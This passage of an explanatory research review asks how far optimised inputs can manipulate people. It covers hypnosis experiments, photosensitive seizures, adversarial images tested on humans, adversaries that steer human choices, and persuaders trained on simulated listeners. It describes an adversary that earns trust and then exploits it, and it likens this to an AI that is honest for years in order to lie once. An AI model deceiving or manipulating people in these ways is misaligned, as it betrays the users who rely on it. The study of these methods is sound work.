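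Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap between laboratory and clinical results. Many of the laboratory experiments tested highly suggestible people separately, whereas Yim and Derbyshire excluded trials that had selected patients for high or low responsiveness. About four in five of the trials they included didn't report suggestibility, so the average may hide strong effects on a few patients. But suggestibility only moderately predicts who benefits from treatment. *Meta-analytic evidence on the efficacy of hypnosis* cites two reviews that found correlations of 0.31 and 0.44 between suggestibility and treatment results, so suggestibility accounts for roughly 10 to 20% of the variation in those results.

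Even in the laboratory, the most responsive group still felt more than half the pain. They were also cooperating with a hypnotist who was trying to help them, so we can't tell from these figures how suggestion would work on someone who wanted to resist.

### Dangerous acts

Two early experiments seemed to show that hypnosis could overcome resistance. In 1939 the psychologist Rowland asked hypnotised people to pick up a live rattlesnake or throw concentrated acid in an assistant's face, and nearly all tried. Only one of 42 unhypnotised people was willing to approach the snake. In 1952 the psychologist Young reported that seven of eight hypnotised people carried out similar acts that they shrank from when awake.

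Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, doubted that these comparisons were fair. Rowland and Young had put strong pressure on the hypnotised people to comply, but much less on the others. Orne and Evans therefore repeated Young's experiment at the University of Sydney with six simulators, people who had shown no response to hypnosis and who tried to fool an experienced hypnotist by pretending to be deeply hypnotised. The hypnotist didn't know who was pretending, so he couldn't treat the simulators differently from the six people who really were hypnotised.

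The hypnotist asked each participant to pick up a venomous red-bellied black snake. As she reached for it, her hand struck a sheet of glass that the experimenters had silently lowered. He then poured fuming nitric acid into a dish, let her watch it dissolve a coin for about a minute, and told her to take the coin out quickly with her bare hand. While he washed her hand, the experimenters secretly replaced the acid with a harmless liquid of the same colour. He then told her that she was furious with his assistant and must throw the acid in the assistant's face.

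Five of the six hypnotised people did everything he asked. The sixth had become upset at the sight of a harmless lizard earlier in the session and didn't continue. All six simulators attempted every task, and some of them threw the dish as well as the liquid.

People who weren't pretending also complied if the experimenter made it clear that he expected them to. In one group of six, five attempted both acid tasks, though two of the five refused to touch the snake. In another group of six, where the experimenter's manner implied that he expected a refusal, three reached for the snake, but only one took the coin out of the acid and threw the liquid. University staff who were shown the tasks informally, outside an experiment, refused all of them.

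In interviews afterwards, nearly all the participants who had complied said they had felt safe because they believed responsible scientists wouldn't let anyone come to harm. They assumed that someone had removed the snake's venom or fangs, that the acid wasn't real, or that the assistant could duck. One thought the assistant was an illusion created with mirrors. The tasks still frightened or disgusted them.

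The simulators' behaviour removes the main evidence that hypnosis had compelled anyone. It doesn't prove that hypnosis can't compel people, and Orne and Evans drew no conclusion on that point. They doubted that a laboratory could ever settle it, because any request a scientist makes there comes with the same reassurance. Orne had already called the question unresolved in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis* (1962), after reviewing experiments and criminal cases. The hypnotised participants did say they had felt more passive and less concerned about the consequences than when awake, so hypnosis may have made compliance easier even though it wasn't necessary.

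Trust in the setting was enough to make people put a hand in acid. That trust was reasonable because the experimenters had taken precautions, but the participants didn't check what those precautions were. Someone who assumes that a company would never release an AI that gives harmful advice might follow dangerous advice for much the same reason, even without a special state of mind or hidden input.

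### Hypnosis without a hypnotist

People respond to suggestions played from a recording. Zech and colleagues collected scores from the Harvard test, in which people listened to a tape, and 88% of them followed at least four of the 11 suggestions. In the experiment by Kekecs and colleagues, the experimenter left the room before the computer program started the recordings. Thompson and colleagues found no difference in pain relief between live and recorded hypnosis, although this was a secondary comparison across studies that differed in other ways.

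Yim and Derbyshire's review allows a more recent comparison among patients. The reductions in pain, in standard deviations, were:

| Delivery | Trials | Average reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 24 | 0.35 | 0.13 to 0.57 |
| Recording | 9 | 0.33 | −0.08 to 0.74 |
| Virtual reality | 6 | 0.31 | −0.13 to 0.75 |

The averages are almost identical, but the intervals for recordings and virtual reality include zero. Machines may therefore work as well as therapists for this kind of pain, or they may not work at all. A trial that randomly assigned enough patients to a therapist or a recording would provide better evidence than comparing separate sets of trials.

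Unlike a recording, a language model can respond to what the person says. It could switch to another suggestion when one failed, or slow down if the person was anxious. None of the 106 trials in the review used a language model, and there seems to be no published trial of hypnosis by one. A therapist can make the same adjustments, but the average benefit from a therapist was hardly larger than from a recording. This gives some reason to doubt that adjusting to the listener would add much, at least for pain. A chatbot could still matter because it could offer sessions to anyone at any hour and learn which suggestions each user follows.

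### Flashing lights

Flashing lights can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, even if they don't expect an effect or trust the source. In these people, the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, is too easily excited. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* explains that a seizure starts when flashes or patterns stimulate a large enough group of neurons there. This is a proven case of an input that bypasses judgment, because the viewer doesn't have to understand or believe anything, and disagreeing with what is on the screen doesn't protect her.

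The best-known example occurred in Japan in December 1997, when an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* showed red and blue light alternating 12 times a second. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* puts the sequence at six seconds, and *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* at four. According to *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*, 685 children had seizures. Of the people who had seizures and went to hospital, 76% had no earlier seizure to warn them.

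Susceptibility again varies greatly. A common estimate is that one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. Between 0.3% and 8% of people, depending on the estimate, show an abnormal brain response to flashing light in a laboratory test, though many of them never have a seizure. *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026) puts the peak ages at 7 to 19. *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* summarises a study of the *Pokémon* case that concluded that deep red flicker may reveal a hidden sensitivity in otherwise healthy young people.

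The flashes in *Pokémon* gave children seizures without changing their opinions or making them carry out instructions. To trigger a seizure, the flashes only had to excite enough neurons at once. Making someone believe a particular claim would be much harder, because the input would have to produce a specific pattern of activity, probably across many parts of the brain and in a different way for each person. The *Pokémon* case shows that sensory input can affect the brain without going through a person's judgment, but it is weak evidence that anyone could use such input to control what a person thinks.

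Seizures triggered by flashing lights also show that people can defend against a harmful input once they know what it looks like. Under international guidelines, broadcasters should now avoid flashes faster than three a second and flashing that fills more than a quarter of the screen. Seizures that doctors attributed to television became less common in Japan after the rules came in. But the rules protect people only where someone applies them. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* describes two patients who had seizures after looking at novelty pens, which broadcasting rules don't cover.

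## Images optimised to mislead human viewers

An image that makes someone see a cat in a picture of an omelette has to act on the brain much more specifically than a flashing light does. Since 2018, researchers have used image-recognition networks to design such images and tested them on people. Changes that are hard to notice shift people's answers slightly, and larger ones can make most viewers name a different animal.

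### How the search works

The researcher starts with a photograph x and a target class t, such as "cat", and looks for an altered photograph x′ that

minimises −log P(t | x′), while |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

P(t | x′) is the probability that the network assigns to "cat" for the altered photograph. Its negative logarithm falls as the probability rises, from 4.6 at 1% to 0.01 at 99%. The second condition prevents any pixel value from changing by more than epsilon. The computer lowers the negative logarithm in small steps, moving any pixel value that goes past the limit back within it.

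Small changes to an image's pixel values can have a large combined effect because there are so many values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 of them. Suppose that moving one value by one level changes the network's score for "cat" by 0.0001. If the effects simply add up, moving every value by two levels in whichever direction raises the score would increase it by about 30. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by less than 0.1. An optimised change can therefore look like faint noise to a person but affect the network's score far more than random noise would.

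To mislead a human viewer, a researcher has to rely on transfer, in which an image optimised against artificial networks also works on the brain. An image optimised against one network may exploit a quirk that no other system has. Optimising it against ten different networks at once tends to produce patterns that all ten respond to, and the brain may respond to some of those too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) treated the human viewer as one more unknown network. They cite earlier work in which an image that fooled five networks was more likely to fool a sixth.

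Elsayed and colleagues also gave their ten networks a simulated retina, a first layer that blurred the picture increasingly towards its edges. The human eye sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze, whereas a network receives the whole picture equally sharply. They calculated the amount of blur from the viewer's distance to the screen, which stopped the search from relying on details that no viewer could make out. Before testing people, they tried the images on two networks that had not been used in the search, and the attack succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

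### A glimpse of a picture

The 38 participants in this experiment saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns. They then had about two seconds to press one of two buttons, choosing between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The pair stayed the same throughout a session. The short exposure caused mistakes even on ordinary photographs, so a small extra effect would be visible. It also gave the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the networks didn't have.

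The alterations had an epsilon of 32, which people could notice, so they might have caused mistakes merely by spoiling the picture. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each alteration upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped version had the same strength and texture but no longer lined up with the animal or vegetable, and it changed the two test networks' answers less than 1.5% of the time.

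Most participants were less accurate with the properly aligned alterations than with the flipped versions: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appear to be the same data and puts the rise in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

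The flipped control isn't perfect, because an aligned alteration may cover a dog's muzzle while the flipped one covers the grass. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave a separate group of people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with aligned alterations and 8.9% with flipped ones. The researchers accept that part of the original effect may come from hiding useful parts of the picture.

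The forced-error condition deals with this problem better. Elsayed and colleagues took a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, and altered it towards "dog" or "cat", with a slightly larger epsilon of 40. Participants still had to answer "dog" or "cat", so every answer was wrong. An alteration that only damaged the picture would not have favoured the targeted animal, but participants chose that animal more often than chance in all three groups of pictures.

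This bias was clear when people answered quickly and not statistically detectable when they answered slowly. Elsayed and colleagues' interpretation is that people may answer faster when the alteration happens to work well and the picture looks more definitely like a dog. The pattern therefore does not establish that taking longer to think removes the effect.

People generally weren't fooled by these pictures when they could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain's feedback connections may make it much more resistant once they have time to act. Or people may remain vulnerable to other images, which the search missed because the surrogate networks had no feedback connections. Only the first explanation would imply a limit on this kind of influence, because the second concerns the method used to find the images.

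### Two versions of one photograph

In the study that Sohl-Dickstein described in his talk, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and made the alterations much smaller, with epsilons of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted, and chose the one that looked more like a particular thing. There were three main experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 people:

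- Both pictures showed, say, a cat. One alteration made the networks more confident that it was a cat and the other made them less confident. People favoured the first by 3 to 5 points more than chance.
- Both pictures showed something other than the target. One had an alteration towards the target and the other had the same alteration reversed left to right. The bias was 5 to 7 points.
- Both pictures showed, say, an omelette. One had an alteration towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

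The third experiment is the most convincing because participants saw the same pair of pictures with different questions, and their answers changed with the question in the direction the networks predicted. Someone who preferred the sharper or less distorted picture would have chosen the same one whatever the question.

The effect grew with epsilon. At an epsilon of 2, people in the third experiment chose the targeted picture 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to design the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. A network's bias on a given picture was also a poor predictor of the human bias, with correlations of only 0.13 to 0.29.

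A 52% result is weak. A participant would average 52% if she noticed a cat-like quality in only 4 pairs out of 100 and guessed in the other 96. She would get all 4 right, plus about 48 of the guesses. The real effect may be spread more evenly over the pairs, but it is no larger than this.

People can also choose between two versions of a picture without mistaking what it shows. A participant can find one omelette slightly more cat-like without thinking it is a cat. Because both pictures show the same omelette, even a tiny difference between them can affect which one she picks. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed altered pictures one at a time and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors, even at an epsilon of 16.

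### Better surrogates and much larger effects

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, changed the surrogate to networks that had gone through adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the network with altered pictures and trains it to classify them correctly anyway. Such a network learns to ignore many of the faint patterns that fool ordinary networks but not people. To fool it, the search has to find other patterns, and these affected people far more.

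The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. When Gaziv and colleagues altered a picture to look less like its original category, about 90% of answers named a different one. When they altered it to look like a category they had selected, participants named that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The 90% and 60% figures include a correction for careless answers.

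Alterations of the same overall size from an ordinary network had no targeted effect, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph from the target category. The disruption was about as strong when people saw the pictures for 800 milliseconds as for 100, so it didn't depend on an unusually short glimpse. Gaziv and colleagues still got 55% when they started from pictures people had posted online, so the method works on more than one carefully chosen set of photographs.

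The size of these alterations has to be converted before it can be compared with epsilon, which limits the change to each value separately. Gaziv and colleagues instead limited the total change, measured by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. With brightness running from 0 to 1, their limit was 30. The alterations were not tiny, since two unrelated photographs in their collection were typically only about 130 apart.

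If a total change of 30 is spread evenly over 150,528 values, each value changes by 30/√150,528, or 0.077, which is about 20 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The alterations were therefore larger on average than the largest change Veerabadran and colleagues allowed to any value, but smaller than the maximum in the 2018 experiment. A limit on the total also lets the search concentrate its changes. If it altered only a tenth of the values, it could change each of them by about 62 levels, enough to draw an ear or a beak.

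| Study | Size of change, out of 255 | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | At most 32 | Name a picture after about 63 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the flipped alteration |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | At most 2 to 16 | Choose between two versions, with no time limit | Target chosen about 53 to 57% of the time (chance: 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | About 20 on average, with no separate limit per pixel | Choose among nine categories after 200 ms | Target chosen 60% of the time (chance: 11%) |

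The viewers in the last result may not have made a mistake. If an alteration adds recognisable parts of a bird to a picture of a dog, someone who answers "bird" may be describing the new picture correctly. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. They could count their participants' answers as wrong because people with more time still gave the original answer. To say that an image fools people who have unlimited time, researchers would need some other standard for what it shows.

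*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small photographs, often fool people too. A network marked wrong on such a picture in a test may therefore be giving the same answer as most human viewers.

Who is right matters less for the question of influence. The viewer never sees the original photograph, so she can't tell that someone has changed it. But if the change works by drawing a recognisable bird, it resembles ordinary photo editing more than a hidden signal that bypasses judgment.

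### How much people and networks agree

Psychologists had already questioned whether people and networks respond to such images in the same way. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) re-examined Zhou and Firestone's experiments with "fooling" images, synthetic patterns that look meaningless to most people but that a network confidently labels as, for example, a volcano. Zhou and Firestone had asked participants to match 48 of these images to 48 labels and reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

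That figure included anyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 images. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, by the same measure, 45% of blindfolded participants would seem to agree with the network. The average participant matched it on about 10% of images, compared with the 2% expected from guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on as many as half.

People's agreement with the network also depended on the other answers on offer. When the alternatives were random, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of these images, but they may have chosen the only label that suited a feature of the image. One image that the network called a volcano, for example, contained a bright orange curve. When Dujmović and colleagues offered alternatives that shared the feature, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the volcano image, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely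 above the 25% expected from guessing.

They also tested images on which many networks agreed. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. This counts against the idea that an image that fools enough networks will also fool a person. Networks can share weaknesses that people don't have, perhaps because the networks' designs and training are so similar.

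But these were synthetic images rather than altered photographs, and the experiments came before the stronger results of 2023. A weak resemblance between people and networks is also enough for some influence. If an orange curve makes someone slightly more likely to answer "volcano", the image has influenced her answer, even if she and the network share no idea of what a volcano looks like. Superficial cues can't easily move her to one answer and away from all similar ones. Gaziv and colleagues came closer to that precision, with eight other animals to choose from, but they needed visible changes.

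### Whether people have adversarial examples

Some vision researchers say that none of this shows that adversarial examples exist for humans. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue for the stricter standard used for machines. A researcher can take any picture and any wrong category and find a tiny change to the picture that makes an ordinary network choose that category. A visual illusion doesn't meet that standard because it works only for a particular arrangement of shapes, and a drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit doesn't meet it either.

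They illustrate this with a photograph of bananas. Changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255, is enough to make a standard network classify it as a crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change this small could make a person do the same. They invite others to refute it with an experiment in which people look straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and must choose between "banana" and "crocodile".

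None of the three studies refutes the conjecture. The 2018 experiment falls well short of the test, as Wichmann and Geirhos point out. Its alterations were more than ten times as large as the test allows, its pairs were similar things such as cats and dogs, and people got only about 75% of the unaltered pictures right. Veerabadran and colleagues used small enough changes, at an epsilon of 2, but people still saw the original object. Gaziv and colleagues moved people from one category to another, but their changes measured 30 on a scale where changing every value by 1% would measure only 3.9, and 40% of the time people did not choose the intended category.

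Part of the disagreement is about what "adversarial example" should mean. Elsayed and colleagues define one as an input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the change is visible. They note that if the change had to be invisible to people, adversarial examples for people would be impossible by definition, because a picture that someone now sees differently has visibly changed.

The stricter definition suits the question of whether networks see as people do, but a manipulator's images don't have to meet it. A manipulator can choose a photograph that is already ambiguous, make changes that people can see but won't recognise as tampering, and ignore the pictures on which the method fails. Even if the crocodile conjecture is true, people could still be open to a good deal of this kind of influence.

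### An argument that such inputs must exist

Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical claim by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if its inputs have enough dimensions and it makes any mistakes on pictures with ordinary random noise or natural variation. Since people make such mistakes, they should have adversarial examples too.

This is plausible because images have so many dimensions that even a very small set of errors lies close to most noisy versions of a photograph. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range to each of a photograph's 150,528 values moves the photograph a distance of about 39, on the scale where Gaziv and colleagues used 30. If a classifier gets 1% of all the possible noisy versions wrong, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the versions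 lie within a distance of 0.23 of one that it gets wrong. If it gets only one version in a million wrong, that distance rises to just 0.48.

The theorem assumes that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, which isn't quite true of people. Wichmann and Geirhos note that human answers vary from one occasion to the next and depend on what came before. Someone who misnames a picture because she blinked, for example, would get it right next time, so the picture didn't cause her mistake. The argument therefore covers only mistakes that a person would reliably make on a given picture, and nobody has measured how common those are.

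Even then, the theorem guarantees only that some error is nearby. That error may not be the one a manipulator wants, and finding it might take more trials on a live person than anyone could run. Veerabadran and colleagues add that people and networks need not share adversarial examples. If they don't, a search using networks would miss the human ones. The argument therefore gives reason to doubt that human vision is perfectly secure, but no estimate of how far anyone could exploit its errors.

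### Looking for a closer match to the brain

If the surrogate limits these attacks, one that matches the brain more closely should produce stronger ones. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried fitting a network to the individual brains of three macaque monkeys. The monkeys had electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. On the first day, the researchers recorded the responses of about ten sites there to thousands of photographs. Overnight, they adjusted an adversarially trained network to predict those responses and used it to alter new photographs. On the second day, they showed the altered photographs to the same monkey.

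In one test, researchers tried to excite a single site without affecting six others. That site fired between 54 and 294 times a second in response to unaltered photographs and averaged 514 in response to altered ones, although the alterations were nearly invisible. The other sites changed much less. Across the wider set of experiments, the intended effect was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects. Each photograph needed its own alteration, since the network predicted that no single pattern would work on all of them.

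This is much finer control than a flashing light has over the brain, but the experiment didn't test whether the monkeys saw anything different, and they may not have. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of activity in this region might correspond to nearly the same experience, which would explain how a barely visible change could affect neurons so strongly. They recorded only about ten sites in a region of roughly 10 million neurons, and the method needs electrodes in the viewer's brain. They speculate that similar alterations might affect connected areas such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, but that remains untested.

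Without electrodes, even good surrogates match people only in part. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained networks disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two networks' labels fitted better. For example, one network might confidently answer "lion" and the other "container ship". On pictures designed to expose its weaknesses, each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority answer from other people predicted a participant's choice at least 85% of the time.

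This test was deliberately hard because the search looked for pictures on which the networks would disagree. Reznik and colleagues' simulations showed that a network whose judgements matched people's could still have scored above 85%. On the same pictures, 17 networks not used in the search agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks that best resisted attack matched people's judgements no better than the rest. Adversarial training greatly improved the surrogates in 2023, but more of it may not keep improving them.

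These mismatches also mean that the experiments on people give only a lower bound on human vulnerability, because a search through a surrogate can find only the weaknesses that the surrogate shares with the viewer. Reznik and colleagues mention an older suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because the search is hard to run on one individual.

### From a label to a belief

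Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both the 2018 study and the one with paired photographs, sees these results as a warning about manipulation in general. He said that he "wouldn't stand a chance" against video, sound and text that a machine generated live for his particular brain, and that he would buy whatever brand of soda it told him to. He was expressing a fear, and it is a large step from misleading people with pictures to controlling what they buy.

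An altered photograph that changes the label a viewer chooses can also change her belief, in the narrow sense that someone who sees a bird in it will normally believe it shows a bird. Even if she reasons perfectly from what she saw, she will reach a false conclusion, as she would with a skilful fake. Asking another viewer may not help, because these images exploit weaknesses people share. But she can look at a different photograph of the same thing, and she can remember that people edit pictures.

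Beliefs about things a picture can't show are much harder to target this way. To search for an image that makes someone believe her bank is failing, a researcher would need a surrogate model that predicts this belief from pixels, and no one has built one. Object recognition is unusually easy to attack because neural networks already do the same task as people, with the same labels and pictures. A belief about a bank also depends on many other things the person knows, and it has to last until she acts on it. The experiments recorded people's immediate answers about pictures and didn't look for lasting effects.

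Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues both raise the possibility of altering a politician's photograph to make him look more trustworthy, but neither group tested this. Researchers could train a model to predict people's first impressions from their ratings of faces, much as RLHF trains a reward model on people's ratings of answers. They could then use the model to search for changes to a photograph that improve its predicted rating, but it is not known whether this would find anything subtler than a friendlier smile.

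Veerabadran and colleagues also point out that a weak effect on each viewer could be reliable across a population. But they found their effect by showing people two versions of the same picture of an omelette, which gave them almost no other basis for choosing. A voter comparing two candidates usually has other reasons to prefer one of them, and a faint pattern in a photograph would have to compete with those reasons.

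## Inputs optimised to steer choices and language processing

The image experiments changed one answer about one picture at a time. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried to steer a series of choices. Their program shifted participants' behaviour without giving them any arguments. It controlled only when rewards arrived, the order in which shapes appeared, or how much money a partner gave back.

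### Practising on a model of people

The researchers started with records of people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions. They trained a small neural network, the surrogate model, on these records to predict a player's next choice from her earlier choices and what followed them. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to play against the surrogate. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different moves and comes to favour those that earn it points. The adversary earned points when the surrogate did what the researchers wanted.

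Finally, the adversary played against new people recruited online. In two of the three games, it adapted to each player. The surrogate took the player's real choices as input, and the adversary used the surrogate's internal state as a running summary of how that person was playing.

Dezfouli and colleagues considered it unfeasible to train the adversary against people from the start, because people respond slowly and the training needs so many games. To choose the best version of the adversary for the first game, they compared 18 settings at nine points in training, with 2,000 simulated games for each combination. This selection step alone took 324,000 games.

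### Choosing between two squares

In the first game, the participant repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, winning either a cent or nothing each time. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make her choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't succeed by rewarding the target more often.

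The surrogate was trained on data from 484 people in an earlier study, and the adversary got it to choose the target 76.4% of the time. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time. Equal rewards would suggest a rate of 50%, though this baseline doesn't come from a control group. Measured against it, the adversary produced a bias of 20 points in real people, about three-quarters of the 26.4 points it produced in simulation.

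The adversary exploited the fact that participants saw only whether the square they chose held a reward. It tended to put rewards on the target when the surrogate predicted that participants would choose it, and on the other square when they were unlikely to choose that one. Rewards that participants missed still counted towards the 25. For example, some simulated players tried the other square, won nothing and went straight back to the target, and the adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

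A participant who came to prefer the target wasn't necessarily reasoning badly, because choosing it had been rewarded more often. Her mistake was like that of the judge who misunderstands how the prosecutor selects his evidence, because she didn't know that the rewards depended on a program's predictions of her choices. If she had known, she could have won some of the hidden rewards by choosing the other square whenever the program predicted she would choose the target.

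The adversary also depended on being trained against the right surrogate. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, and it steered that algorithm to the target 73.4% of the time, but the model of human players only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the human model steered the Q-learning model to the target 55.2% of the time. People were similar enough to one another for the method to work on people it had not been trained on, but steering a different kind of learner required a different strategy.

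### Pressing a key or holding back

The second game had 350 turns. The participant had to press the space bar when she saw one shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when she saw another, such as a blue triangle. Ninety per cent of the shapes required a press. The adversary tried to cause as many mistakes as possible, but it could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about how the participant was responding.

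The surrogate learned from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. The 139 people who saw the adversary's order made 11.7 mistakes on average (about 3.3% of turns), compared with 9.5 (about 2.7%) when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues included only people who made fewer than 32 mistakes, so the effect on less careful players could differ.

People found it harder to hold back late in the game, and the adversary moved more of the "do nothing" shapes there. It didn't put them all at the end, since a run of them would have made people more alert. The researchers consider any significant effect an achievement in such a simple task. But two extra mistakes in 350 turns is a small effect, and a program that controls only the order of shapes may not be able to do much more.

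### Sharing money

The third game had ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units, worth one cent each, and could invest any number of them with a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the total. It could not take money that the participant didn't invest.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds. It began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If a player invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage her. Nobody programmed it to win people's trust and then exploit it. The AI that is honest for years in order to lie once follows the same strategy over a longer period. The adversary found the strategy because the surrogate invested more after generous repayments.

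This adversary played against 209 people and earned significantly more than a partner that chose its repayments at random, which had played against 232 other people. The difference in earnings doesn't measure how far the adversary changed people's behaviour, because the random partner gave back half of what it received on average, and a partner that gave back less would have earned more from the same investments. The random games provide clearer evidence that repayments influence people, since players generally invested more after a larger repayment.

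The researchers trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If the participant invested 10 units, the adversary received 30 and returned about a third, which left both players with 20. If she invested fewer than 5, no repayment could make their earnings equal, so the adversary repaid generously in the early rounds to encourage larger investments. Among 155 people, this adversary left a smaller gap in earnings than either of the other partners. The method can therefore steer people towards a fair result as well as a bad one. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

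### Sentences that excite the brain's language areas

*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) looked for sentences that would produce unusually strong or weak activity in the language network, a group of connected brain areas that respond to spoken and written language. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences while a scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The researchers fed the same sentences to the language model GPT2-XL and fitted a formula that predicted the language network's average response from the model's internal representation of each sentence.

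They then used the formula to rank about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts. They chose the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest, and showed them to people whose data they hadn't used to fit the formula.

| New participants | Order of sentences | Response to "high" sentences, compared with ordinary ones | Response to "low" sentences, compared with ordinary ones |
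|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mixed together | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| 4 | One kind at a time | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |

The effect went in the same direction in both experiments, but its size differed so much that it is hard to say how strong it is. The percentages refer to the extra signal that a sentence produces, so a fall of 97.5% means that reading the sentence added almost nothing to the signal, not that the region shut down.

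The sentences show why this isn't control over belief. One "high" sentence was "Turin loves me not, nor will", and one "low" sentence was "We were sitting on the couch." Tuckute and colleagues asked other people to rate the sentences, and the network tended to respond more strongly to those that made less sense and were less grammatical, with correlations of about −0.3 for each. Odd sentences probably require more processing, but struggling with the sentence about Turin doesn't make a reader believe it.

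The formula also predicted just one number for each sentence, the average activity of the whole network. "Your bank is sound" and "Your bank is failing" could easily produce the same number, although they support opposite beliefs. The experiment didn't measure what the readers believed.

Other brain areas may be harder to target in this way. The language network's response to a given sentence was fairly similar across people, which is why a formula fitted to five readers worked on others. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that a perfect model could achieve a correlation of at most 0.56 with those five readers' average response in the language network, compared with 0 to 0.27 in two other networks that scientists associate with higher-level thought. If a belief depends on activity that varies this much between people, a model of some readers' brains won't be much use for influencing others.

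### Persuaders trained on simulated people

To train a persuader the way Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary, researchers need a surrogate that predicts what a person will believe after reading a message. They usually tell a second language model to play the listener. In *ToMAP* (2025), each argument earned the persuader a reward based on how far it shifted the simulated listener's attitude. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that rewarding changes in the listener's beliefs after every turn led to a full-acceptance rate 16.7 percentage points higher than the best method that rewarded only the final outcome.

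Such gains can carry over to other simulated listeners. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained small persuaders against a single Llama model, and they also did better against Mistral and Qwen models, so they had learned more than the quirks of one listener. But in the experiments with fooling images, networks agreed with one another far more than with people, and language models may also share weaknesses that people don't have.

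Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found one such weakness in simulated listeners. Merely repeating "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim, shifted their beliefs more than real arguments from GPT-5 did. For example, on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, repetition alone raised one listener's belief score from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments for the same side hardly changed it.

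They also built a different listener, which keeps a numerical estimate for the claim and for several related beliefs. It splits each message into separate points, adjusts the relevant estimates slightly for each one, and then uses a language model to write a reply. Another language model rated how human each listener seemed, and gave real people 80.0 out of 100.

| Simulated listener | Human-likeness score | Movement under repetition, compared with GPT-5's arguments | Rank of repetition among six persuaders |
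|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 64.7 | 7.6 points more | 2nd |
| Language model with a description of related beliefs | 64.2 | 9.8 points more | 1st |
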